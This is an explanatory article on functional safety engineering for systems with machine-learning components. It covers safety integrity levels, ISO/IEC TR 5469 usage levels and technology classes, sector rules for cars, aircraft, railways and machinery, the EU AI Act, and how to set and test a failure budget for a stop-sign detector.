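# Functional safety and attack resistance of systems with AI components: containing defects and managing changes in dependencies

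## What functional safety is and why learned components strain it

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with equipment whose electronics or software must act correctly to keep people from harm. Examples include anti-lock brakes, railway signals, emergency shut-down systems in chemical plants and the controls that limit the dose of a radiotherapy machine. A protective measure counts as functional safety only if it works by responding correctly to an input. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the field's parent standard, IEC 61508, illustrates this with an electric motor (IEC, 2004). A heat sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat qualifies, while heat-resistant insulation does not, because it guards against the same danger without responding to anything.

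The methods have a good record. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so someone who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) includes this figure and examines what happens to these methods when part of the system is a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by people. Its main finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and will have to reconcile them.

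### A blade under a cover

The IEC's worked example of functional safety is a machine without AI that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. The blade is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. Risk combines how often the harm happens with how severe it is, so here it depends on whether the operator cleans the blade many times a day or less than once a month, and on whether the injury would be a bruise or the loss of a hand.

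The engineers use a hazard analysis to determine what has to happen: when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. This is the safety function, a function that must work to bring the system to a safe state or keep it there. They use a risk assessment to determine how dependable the function has to be, which they express as an integrity level. IEC gives this function safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2) on a scale from 1 to 4. No level reduces the risk to zero. The National Academies treat a system as safe when its risk is below what society tolerates in that context, so the same aircraft may be allowed more risk in military service than when it carries paying passengers.

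The engineers then write a safety case to convince others. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the blade, the top claim might be that an operator who cleans the machine will not touch a moving blade, to the standard SIL 2 requires. The evidence for it would include measurements of the switch, stopping tests with a worn brake, a calculation of failure rates, and some reason to believe that nobody runs the machine with the cover off. That last item concerns the operating conditions, which are the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. If the machine is used in other conditions, the rest of the argument no longer shows that it is safe.

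Each SIL corresponds to a range of permitted failure. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the figures below from IEC 61508. The column that applies depends on how often the function has to act.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (one demand a year or more, or continuous use) | Probability of failing on demand (less than one demand a year) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ |
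| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ |

Because an operator cleans the blade every day, its guard falls in the per-hour column and must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or roughly 114 years of non-stop running. For SIL 4, the same calculation gives more than 11,000 years. Lundteigen notes that some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, while railway signalling relies on it.

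The level also determines how much care the work requires, because the numbers don't cover some kinds of failure. At SIL 3 and above, IEC 61508 highly recommends automated checks on the error-prone parts of a programming language. Cars use the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, the strictest. Engineers derive it from the severity of the harm, how often the situation arises and how well the driver can control it. Aviation uses the development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no effect on safety.

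### Broken, badly made, or not good enough

A bit flip in the memory of the blade's controller is a random hardware fault. It happens by chance, so engineers can give it a rate, add that to the other rates and compare the sum with the table. If a programmer typed 50 mm where the specification had 5 mm, the fault is systematic. A rate makes little sense for it, because the fault is in every copy of the machine and causes a failure every time somebody lifts the cover by 20 mm.

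In both cases the machine departs from what its designers intended. A component with a functional insufficiency works as they intended but is not good enough for a situation it meets. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers this problem in road vehicles and singles out functions that use machine learning as a place to expect it (ISO, 2022).

A test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, shows what such an insufficiency can look like. Three 2023 cars with automatic emergency braking drove at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road at night. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips, under three levels of street lighting (Spivey, 2024). Two of the cars struck it in most runs (Safety+Health, *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says*). The third, a Subaru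 Forester, avoided it in all but one run (CarExpert, *Reflective clothing could make you invisible to AEB systems*). IIHS warned that the clothing that makes people stand out to human drivers may hide them from these systems (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025).

Imagine an engineer taking one of the failing cars apart. The memory is intact and the code matches its design. The engineer fits a brand-new unit, and the car hits the mannequin again. On that evidence the detector computed just what its training had led it to compute, and the answer was wrong for a person in a reflective jacket. (The IIHS tests ran on whole cars, so they cannot settle whether the camera or the software lost the figure. Either would count as an insufficiency if nothing had broken.)

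The missed pedestrian could also be called a systematic fault, since the miss recurs whenever the jacket does. ISO concedes that this reading is possible, but separates the two for a practical reason. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it, and an engineer would find no such departure in the missed pedestrian. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) makes the same criticism of applying ISO 26262 alone to driver assistance. The remedies also differ from those for a systematic fault, and include better sensors, more training data or a limit on where the function may operate. The distinction is less clear when the cause lies in the data. If the people who labelled the training images forgot to draw boxes around anyone in a reflective jacket,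 they made a mistake that a reviewer could have caught, and "systematic" seems a fair word for it.

### Four habits that stop working

Functional safety has faced a similar problem before. When programmable controllers reached industry in the 1980s, many safety engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Lundteigen recounts that relays were easier to understand, whereas software faults could stay hidden for long periods and updates could introduce new ones. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, grew out of the effort to address these doubts. Software became acceptable if people specified what it should do, coded it in restricted ways and checked the result against the specification. Learned components fall well short of these conditions.

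In the blade's software, an auditor can point to the line that compares the cover's position with 5 mm, and then to the sentence in the specification that requires it. The auditor can't do this for a pedestrian detector, because nobody knows how to specify in terms of pixels what a person looks like. According to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. That specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect every possible input. Between the examples, the component's behavior depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two known ones should get an answer between theirs. Some learning methods make this hard to guarantee.

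Code review has a different limitation. A reviewer can read the program that runs a neural network, but the network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, that an algorithm has set. Researchers are working on ways to extract explanations from them, but the National Academies judge it currently impossible to find gaps and errors by inspecting the inside of a large model. The coding rules in IEC 61508, such as avoiding recursion and pointers, do not solve the problem either, because a detector's software could obey all of them and the car could still hit the man in the jacket.

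Boundary-value testing checks inputs at and around the point where a system's behaviour changes, because mistakes tend to be concentrated there. A tester of the blade's guard tries 4.9 mm, 5.0 mm and 5.1 mm. This works because the tester knows where the boundary is. An image classifier has boundaries too, but they run through a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixel values, and no engineer chose where. Nearness also loses its usual meaning in that space, because almost every image is far from every other when measured in raw pixel values. The National Academies show a picture of a school bus that AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, classified correctly until researchers made small changes to many of its pixels. AlexNet classified the altered picture as an ostrich, although the two pictures look identical to the eye.

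The fourth habit is to assume that a small change has a local effect, which is so ordinary that engineers seldom state it. If somebody changes the guard's 5 mm to 4 mm, a colleague can list what that affects. Training, by contrast, adjusts the parameters together to reduce the error over the whole set of examples, and it tends to improve accuracy on common cases while reducing it on rare ones. A team that adds ten thousand pictures of reflective jackets and retrains may therefore unintentionally change how the detector handles children on bicycles. Freezing most of the parameters reduces how many change, but those that do can still affect inputs unrelated to jackets.

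The National Academies compare a 5 percent error rate, which they call excellent on the image benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety engineers ask of critical subsystems. They conclude that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close the gap. The comparison is rough, because ImageNet is an old test that counts errors per picture, while the SIL figures count dangerous failures per hour or per demand. A car's detector also sees the same pedestrian in many frames, and one bad frame rarely hurts anybody, but successive frames are similar, so whatever hides a person in one will often hide them in the next. The true gap can't be calculated from those two numbers, and demonstrating a very low failure rate by testing is also difficult. The National Academies' advice to plan for perception that is sometimes wrong still seems sound.

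Learned components do not necessarily make systems less safe. Engineers want them because they can cope with open worlds, environments that nobody has fully mapped or modelled and that hand-written rules cannot fully cover. IIHS estimates that pedestrian emergency braking cuts pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall, although Spivey notes that earlier research found the reduction by day and not at night. Learned components do make the safety case harder to support, because a claim about how a component will handle novel objects assumes that the ones engineers tested resemble the ones it will meet in use. The National Academies point out that no one can check this assumption before the system is in use.

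### When somebody chooses the input

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to make the system fail, as safety analysis in the narrow sense does. Security analysis assumes an attacker who chooses the input. The difference matters a great deal for the figures in the SIL table, because they describe failures that occur by chance. If one image in ten million fools a detector, the detector will rarely encounter such an image by chance. But an attacker who has found one can present it every time, so the one-in-ten-million figure no longer predicts how often the detector will fail.

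IEC states in the 2004 guide that IEC 61508 excludes precautions against unauthorised persons from its scope. According to IEC's summary, the draft of the next edition sets requirements on malevolent action only for the hazard and risk analysis. ISO 21448 also leaves attacks to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. This division was reasonable for the blade, because somebody had to walk up to the machine and tape down a switch to defeat the guard. But a pedestrian detector takes its input from the open street. The National Academies report that researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers and similar modifications, which requires no access to the computer.

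A safety case that ignores attackers is now incomplete. *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, a summary from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), states, "A system has to be secure to be safe." In learned components, the same weakness can also cause both safety and security failures. If a reflective jacket exposes a weakness by accident, an attacker could use optimisation software to search for that weakness deliberately.

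### Upstream and downstream

*Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) defines a safety function as running end to end, from the device that senses, through the logic, to the device that acts. For pedestrian braking, this chain can consist of a camera, a detector and a brake controller. The camera is upstream of the detector because the detector processes the camera's output, and the brake controller is downstream because it acts on the detector's output. A dependency is anything whose change can alter the system's behaviour, including each link in this chain.

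Changing a camera's lens may make a detector less accurate even though the detector's file stays the same, because the images no longer resemble those from training. According to ISO, the optical properties of the windscreen and vibration from the way a sensor is mounted can also matter.

Trouble can also start in the middle of the chain. Suppose the brake controller acts when the detector reports a person with a probability above 0.8. A new detector makes fewer mistakes overall but reports lower probabilities, such as 0.7 for a pedestrian the old detector put at 0.85. Both parts pass their own tests, but the car does not brake for that pedestrian. The National Academies want learned components to report calibrated probabilities, so that predictions reported at 0.99 are correct 99 percent of the time. Calibration would keep the meaning of 0.8 the same from one detector to the next, though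 a new calibrated detector could still give a particular pedestrian a lower probability than the old one did.

Other upstream dependencies do not appear on any wiring diagram. The detector depends on the pictures its makers used, the people who labelled them and often a base model that another company trained. When that company releases a new version and the detector's makers build on it, the car gets a different detector even if its camera, brakes and wiring stay the same.

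## Choosing the standard and classifying the use of AI

Engineers have to establish what the AI does in a system before they can work through the system's dependencies, because the AI's role determines which standards and laws apply. The same pedestrian detector needs strong supporting evidence if it operates a car's brakes, but very little if it sorts photographs for an archive.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the broadest guide to this decision. ISO and IEC published it in January 2024, and India adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). As a technical report, it gives information and advice but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer can't claim to comply with it. Its most useful part classifies AI by usage level, which describes what the AI does, and by technology class, which describes how far engineers can show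 that the AI does this safely.

### Usage levels and technology classes

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make the function's decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make those decisions, as with some diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps only during development, on a function that can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Helps only during development, on a function that cannot |
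| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Sits outside the safety function, and segregation keeps it from having any effect |

An AI technology belongs in Class I if engineers can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards. It belongs in Class II if those standards cover only part of the work but engineers can find additional methods to cover the rest. It belongs in Class III if no known methods would reduce the risk enough.

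TR 5469 allows engineers to treat a component as Class I even if it is labelled "AI", for example when an algorithm learns the parameters of a simple formula and engineers then analyse and verify them. One component can also contain elements of several classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network are ordinary software and fall in Class I, while the trained network more likely falls in Class II or III.

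At levels A1 to C, existing methods are enough for Class I, while Class II needs further requirements chosen for the application. According to the report, no adequate set of requirements was known for Class III at the time of publication. At Level D, existing methods are enough for every class because the AI cannot affect safety. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning in service.

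The choice between Class II and Class III depends on whether the extra methods are convincing. The report presents its table as an example and gives no threshold for this, so two competent teams could put the same network in different classes.

### A brake trigger, a controller and a coding tool

If a learned detector in a car triggers the emergency brake without the driver's confirmation, it makes the safety function's decision, so this use is Level A1. The network is Class II if the team can assemble a credible set of extra methods for it, such as checks on the coverage of the training data and tests tied to the hazards. If the team can't, the network is Class III, and TR 5469 offers no way to rely on it for braking.

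If the network only checked the camera for dirt, it would be a diagnostic, at Level A2. TR 5469 warns that the assessment can change with the diagnostic's role. If the car relies on this check alone to switch off a blinded detector, failing to notice dirt could be as serious as failing to detect a pedestrian.

The second case is a chemical reactor with a learned controller that sets the heating. A conventional trip, consisting of a pressure switch and relay, cuts the heating at a fixed limit. The controller is not part of the safety function, but its use is Level C rather than Level D because it can change how often the trip has to act. TR 5469 gives an AI technique with this effect as its example of Level C.

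Suppose a reactor's pressure trip fails on one demand in 200, which is within SIL 2. With the old controller, the pressure reached the limit once every 20 years, so the trip would fail to keep it below the limit about once every 4,000 years. The learned controller gets more product out of the reactor by running closer to the limit, and reaches it once every two years. The trip has not changed, but it would now fail to contain the pressure about once every 400 years. If demands rise to one a year or more, the engineers also have to judge the trip by its dangerous failures per hour instead of its failures per demand.

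The team could argue for Level D by designing the trip to handle a controller that misbehaves all the time and giving the trip its own sensor and processor. That costs more, but they wouldn't have to prove much about the network.

In the third case, a language model drafts the code for the trip, and the finished product contains no AI. This use is Level B1 because a trip acts automatically. It would be Level B2 if the model had drafted code for a function that makes no decisions by itself. On a strict reading, a large language model seems to belong in Class III because its parameters are too complex to verify, and TR 5469 has no adequate methods for Class III at Level B1. However, the model's output is ordinary code, which a reviewer can compare line by line with the specification.

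The European Union's aviation regulator proposes a more practical rule in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). A tool may need no qualification of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, they should qualify the tool to a degree that matches the risk. A reviewer who skims the code because it looks right has not fully verified it and is therefore relying on the tool.

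### From advice to requirements

ISO and IEC are now developing TR 5469 into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can set requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it. Progress has been slow. ISO and IEC registered the project for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* in May 2024, and the comment period on the committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed only on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early stage, and further rounds of work will follow.

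The delay matters because the next edition of IEC 61508 depends on this series. According to BSI's summary in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft of the first part applies to Class I algorithms as it stands and to Class II algorithms in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440. It does not apply to Class III. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force, and it has no route designed for a trained network.

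### Cars

Car makers use ISO 26262 for faults and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as a reflective jacket at night, that can turn a weakness in the function into a hazard. They classify driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. Design changes reduce the known hazardous scenarios, and simulation and road testing help find the unknown ones. The manufacturer must set and justify a criterion for the remaining risk, since the standard gives no universal figure.

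ISO 21448 covers only functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings, so it leaves out an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, includes such controllers. It adapts and extends both older standards for the AI parts of a vehicle, and covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and outputs that are not good enough. It doesn't name TR 5469's classes and levels, but ISO notes that its guidance corresponds to levels A1, A2 and C.

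The lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 starts from safety requirements that the vehicle's designers have derived from their hazard analysis. The AI team refines these into requirements for the learned component and chooses an architecture and development measures to meet them. It also treats each dataset as an engineered product, with its own safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. The team then tests the whole AI system and analyses its safety. After release, it collects data from the field, periodically re-evaluates the safety argument and, if necessary, retrains the model and approves it again.

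A cause-and-effect chain links root causes to errors in the AI system and classifies those errors by their effect on safety. For example, if a car doesn't brake for a pedestrian in a reflective jacket, the chain might start with a training set that contained few such jackets, which led the detector to miss the person. The team can then set a requirement on the dataset, test specifically for reflective clothing, or add a second sensor that would detect the pedestrian.

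ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how safe an AI system must be. ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. The manufacturer must therefore argue for each project that the risk is acceptably low. The document also does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. It gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, so a car maker whose engineers write code with a language model needs other guidance. ISO now lists the document as due for revision. ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 cover deliberate attacks, and UN Regulation 156 covers software updates.

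### Aircraft

EASA classifies AI by how it shares authority with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels differ from TR 5469's usage levels, which depend on the AI's place in the safety function. EASA also considers the severity of a possible failure, so a Level 1 system whose bad advice could endanger the aircraft would still need strong evidence.

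On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The specifications cover development, testing and monitoring in service. An organisation would have to define each system's operating conditions, show that the system's training, validation and test data represent them, keep those datasets independent of one another, and keep records that an investigator could trace.

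In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it is initially limiting how critical an AI system's function may be. It also bans safety-related AI from learning in operation, so developers have to retrain offline and introduce the new model through a controlled, documented change. TR 5469 justifies such a ban on the grounds that a system that keeps learning gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. However, a known weakness then stays in the fleet until a new version has gone through the whole process.

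NPA 2025-07 is a general framework and does not by itself change the rules for aircraft design, air traffic control or maintenance. EASA planned a second proposal to change those rules, and Unmanned Airspace reported that it would follow in 2026. EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference does not list that proposal among the agency's recent work. It does list a new issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, dated 3 June 2026, which extends the guidance to Level 3 systems and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. EASA took comments on the new issue until 12 August. An applicant can use these documents to plan a discussion with the regulator, but they are not settled law.

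Industry is writing a companion on the engineering process. Conventional aviation software standards rely on tracing each requirement down to lines of code, which a trained network does not allow. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are jointly writing the intended replacement for that part of the work, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. EUROCAE released a draft for comment on 1 August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the same month, gives June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE has scheduled the supporting information and an analysis of what the document lacks for reinforcement learning for June 2027.

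### Railways and machinery

The European standard for railway software is EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and was amended in 2026. Like IEC 61508, it grades software up to SIL 4 and relies on evidence from requirements, reviews and tests, with the people who check the software independent of those who build it. This process works well for a program that calculates a train's stopping distance but poorly for a camera system that looks for people on the track, for the same reasons as with a car's pedestrian detector. TR 5469's classification is not specific to any industry, so a railway engineer can use it to separate the parts that EN 50716 handles well from the neural network, which needs more than that standard provides.

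Machinery is different because the main document is a law. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. The maker of the machine with the rotating blade might replace the 5 mm cover switch with a camera that has learned to recognise hands. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, so the manufacturer could not certify such a component alone. Control systems of this kind must also keep the machine within its defined task and space, allow people to correct it at any time, and record data about safety decisions.

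The phrase "self-evolving" clearly fits a system that learns in service, but it fits less well if the manufacturer trained the hand detector once and then froze it. The wording of the list does not settle whether such a detector is included, so a cautious manufacturer would ask an assessment body before finalizing the design.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by listed EU product laws and needs third-party assessment. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main duties for these systems to 2 August 2028. The date is 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Products whose type is already on the market by the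 relevant date can stay there without meeting the new duties, unless their design changes significantly. A manufacturer who retrains a model therefore has to consider whether this changes the product's design enough for the duties to apply.

The same amendment redefined "safety component". A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software for convenience or performance does not count unless its failure would endanger people or property. The reactor's learned controller is hard to classify because the definition does not specify how much credit to give to other protections. Its maker could argue that its purpose is output and that the trip catches its failures. A regulator could reply that more frequent demands on the trip add to the danger, as the calculation above showed.

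Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their life. The provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must limit the risk that biased outputs become future inputs. The security threats listed in the article include poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A product that meets the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the article's cybersecurity requirements. Article 15 sets no failure rates, so an engineer still needs a standard or a reasoned argument to decide what "appropriate" means.

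Article 15 will never apply directly to many of the systems discussed here. Cars, aircraft and railways are in a part of the product list where sector laws are to adopt the Act's requirements in their own form, which is why EASA wrote its proposal. The European Union moved machinery to that part too, and the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices remain in the part where the Act applies directly, but by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where equivalent rules in product law can replace particular duties.

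### Whether a learned component can carry a high integrity claim

Engineers disagree about whether they may claim a level such as SIL 3 for a large neural network alone, or must always back it with conventional protection. A small model whose parameters engineers can check falls in Class I, and they can treat it like other software.

The case for always requiring conventional protection is that most of the evidence an integrity level requires for software does not exist for a large neural network. That evidence comes from specifying, reviewing and tracing the software, and it gives confidence that people have kept out systematic faults. An integrity level also limits random hardware faults, and this limit works as well for a chip running a neural network as for any other chip. The draft IEC 61508 therefore allows integrity levels for hardware that runs algorithms of any class, according to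 BSI's summary. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and that rules should not give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings.

Class II exists to let a learned component perform a safety function if additional methods make up for what established methods miss, and the draft IEC 61508 accepts this in principle. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three designs from a draft of TR 5469. The first has a simple non-AI backup, and the second has a supervisor that keeps the AI within known safe limits. The third, for cases where neither is available, uses several learned components and a voter that compares or combines their outputs.

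Requiring conventional protection to back up the detector in every case would rule out pedestrian emergency braking. Conventional protection works for the reactor because pressure is easy to measure and the safe limit is known, but no switch can detect a pedestrian. A simple rule that braked for every radar echo would stop the car for drain covers and cause rear-end collisions.

The argument for an exception is sound, but it supports only a claim below SIL 3, because the lack of a conventional substitute for some useful functions is not evidence that a network can meet a high target. The specification that would set requirements for the Class II route is also unfinished. For now, it is more defensible to divide the safety claim between conventional software and the learned component. In emergency braking, conventional software can limit how hard and how long the car brakes without the driver's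 consent, and can support a high integrity claim for preventing dangerous false stops. The learned detector supports a more modest claim that it will detect most pedestrians in time, while the driver remains responsible for the rest. A driverless car has no driver to take that responsibility, so much more of the claim depends on the detector and the measures designed around it.

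## Setting a failure budget and testing against it

A learned detector will sometimes be wrong, so the engineers who rely on it have to set a failure budget, which is how often they can accept an error. They start with a limit on harmful events for the whole vehicle and divide it among the parts until each team has a number it can test.

Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer sets the vehicle's limit. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* lists four principles that can justify a limit. The system should be at least as good overall as what it replaces, its benefits should outweigh any new risks, the manufacturer should have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the system should add little to the risk of death that people already face. These principles can lead to different conclusions. The benefits of a braking system that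 prevents ten deaths and causes one outweigh its new risk, but a regulator may still ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have prevented the death it caused. The paper's example uses a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres.

### From missed signs to frames

Hawkins (2025) works through such a budget for a camera system that detects stop signs in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI. The vehicle's safety analysis first sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins doesn't specify this limit, but if it were one, and the car encountered 500 stop signs over that distance, the budget would be one missed sign in 500, or 0.2 percent.

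The detector works on single frames of video, so it has many chances to detect each sign as the car approaches. Separate software collects the results and decides whether a sign is there. The system's architect therefore has to specify how many detections this software needs, and how far from the sign it needs them for the car to stop without braking hard. That distance depends on the car's top speed and on how well it brakes in bad road conditions. Hawkins concludes that the detector must find any stop sign within 80 metres on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95 percent of frames.

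Two more requirements limit other errors. A car that stops for a sign that isn't there may be hit from behind, so Hawkins limits false detections with a figure of 99 percent per frame. This could mean either that the detector must report no sign in at least 99 percent of the frames without one, or that it must never report a non-existent sign with more than 99 percent confidence. A test team would need to settle which is meant before it could set a pass mark. The detector must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because a car on the main carriageway could otherwise brake for a sign meant for traffic leaving the motorway.

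### What 95 percent of frames leaves open

At 15 metres per second, a car covers the last 80 metres in 5.3 seconds. A camera running at 10 frames a second takes about 53 frames in that time, and the detector can miss two or three of them and still meet the requirement.

Two detectors that both score 95 percent can miss different numbers of signs. The first drops two or three frames on every approach, and the car stops every time. The second finds 19 of every 20 signs in every frame but never finds the twentieth, perhaps because it is faded or half hidden by a branch. Over 1,000 miles, the second detector misses 25 of the 500 signs, which is 25 times the budget.

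The difference depends on whether frames share errors. If each frame had an independent 5 percent chance of a miss, three frames would be enough, because the detector would miss a sign in all three only once in 8,000 signs. The same calculation for 53 frames gives one miss in about 10⁶⁹ signs, which is not credible. Successive frames are only 1.5 metres apart and show the same faded sign, so taking more frames with a faster camera does not make their errors independent.

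The car can't use all 53 frames either. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 37.5 metres to stop from this speed. The software must therefore confirm the sign during the first 42.5 metres, or about 28 frames, when the sign looks smallest.

False detections have the same problem. If the budget allows a false sign in 1 percent of frames, a detector running at ten frames per second can report one every ten seconds on average. If these errors are independent, software that waits for three in a row reduces them to about one every 28 hours. An advertising board that resembles a stop sign will still pass that filter, because the detector detects it in frame after frame.

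A safer requirement would count signs instead of frames. For example, the detector might have to find at least 499 out of 500 signs in enough frames before the car reaches the last point where it can brake gently. The frame score would still be useful during development, as would a record of the longest run of missed frames.

The same problem arises beyond stop signs. The *Necessity* paper sets requirements for a component that checks whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. The component must be right at least 99 percent of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. If it gives five answers a second, it gives 180,000 in ten hours, and 1 percent of those is 1,800. It would still meet both limits if all 1,800 wrong answers came in a row and counted as one false classification lasting six minutes, during which a driver could travel a long way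 on the wrong road.

### One score for three requirements

The developers need a measure they can calculate from labelled pictures. Hawkins chooses mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the real signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct, and how well its boxes fit the signs. The detector must score at least 0.90.

A combined score can hide missed signs, because a model can make up for them with fewer false alarms. It also measures position by how well the detector's box fits the true box, rather than in metres. Fit is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a distant sign is 9 pixels wide and high, and the detector draws a box of 10 by 10 pixels around it. The fit is 0.81, well above the 0.5 that many benchmarks accept. But if the car judges distance from the size of the box, it will place a sign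 that is 80 metres away at 72 metres, an error of 8 metres when the limit is 1.2. Hawkins therefore asks the developers to calculate real distances from the images before they rely on 0.90 in place of the three original requirements.

### Data and the independent test

As a second requirement, the model must reach 0.90 across a list of conditions. Rain, fog and the angle of glare each have four settings, while ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs each have three. Hawkins then derives requirements for the data.

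| Requirement on the data | What the developers do in the example |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | Use a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Start from German images and remove the signs that do not apply |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even a partly hidden one | Train the labelling staff and check random samples |
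| Every type of sign has the same number of samples | Merge the rare wildlife warnings into one class and use fewer speed-limit signs |
| Samples cover each viable combination of conditions | Add synthetic fog, glare and rain |

Some of these answers are weaker than they look. Even with foreign signs removed, most signs are on the opposite side of the picture from where they would appear to a car in Britain, because Germans drive on the right. The last row is even harder to answer. Six conditions with those settings make 1,728 combinations, and with 43 types of sign there are more than 74,000 cases to cover, but the whole collection has only about 52,000 images. Many combinations, such as strong sun glare in the dark, are unrealistic, but many of the remaining cases would still have no real picture.

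The developers keep back 20 percent of the images for internal testing. They train many candidate models, discard those that miss the requirements, and choose among the rest by weighing missed signs against false detections. The chosen model's internal score is slightly too high, since a model can score best partly by luck on those images. Hawkins therefore requires a separate verification set, made by people who took no part in the development. The set loses its value if the developers repeatedly test on it and fix what fails, because they are then fitting the model to it. The split also has to be by sign rather than by frame, because otherwise the model may be tested on a picture taken a tenth of a second after one it was trained on.

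The verification set deliberately contains extra pictures of extreme conditions and of combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. These help the team find weaknesses, but the average score on the set does not predict the rate of misses on the road. To estimate that rate, a team has to weight the results for each condition by how often the car will meet it.

Separate results for each condition also matter for the budget. Suppose 2 percent of the stop signs the car meets are in thick fog, and the detector misses half of those. Those misses alone amount to 1 percent of all signs, five times the budget, but barely change the overall score. Hawkins treats fog as the main worry for this camera and asks that the detector be no worse in it than a competent human driver. In a test with artificial haze, the chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. Someone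 still has to convert that setting to metres of visibility so that the car can avoid driving in thicker fog.

The *Necessity* paper limits differences between groups directly, allowing accuracy to vary by no more than 2 percentage points between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads. Error rates can still differ widely within this limit. If accuracy is 99 percent in the city and 97 percent in the country, rural drivers face three times the error rate.

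### How much a clean test proves

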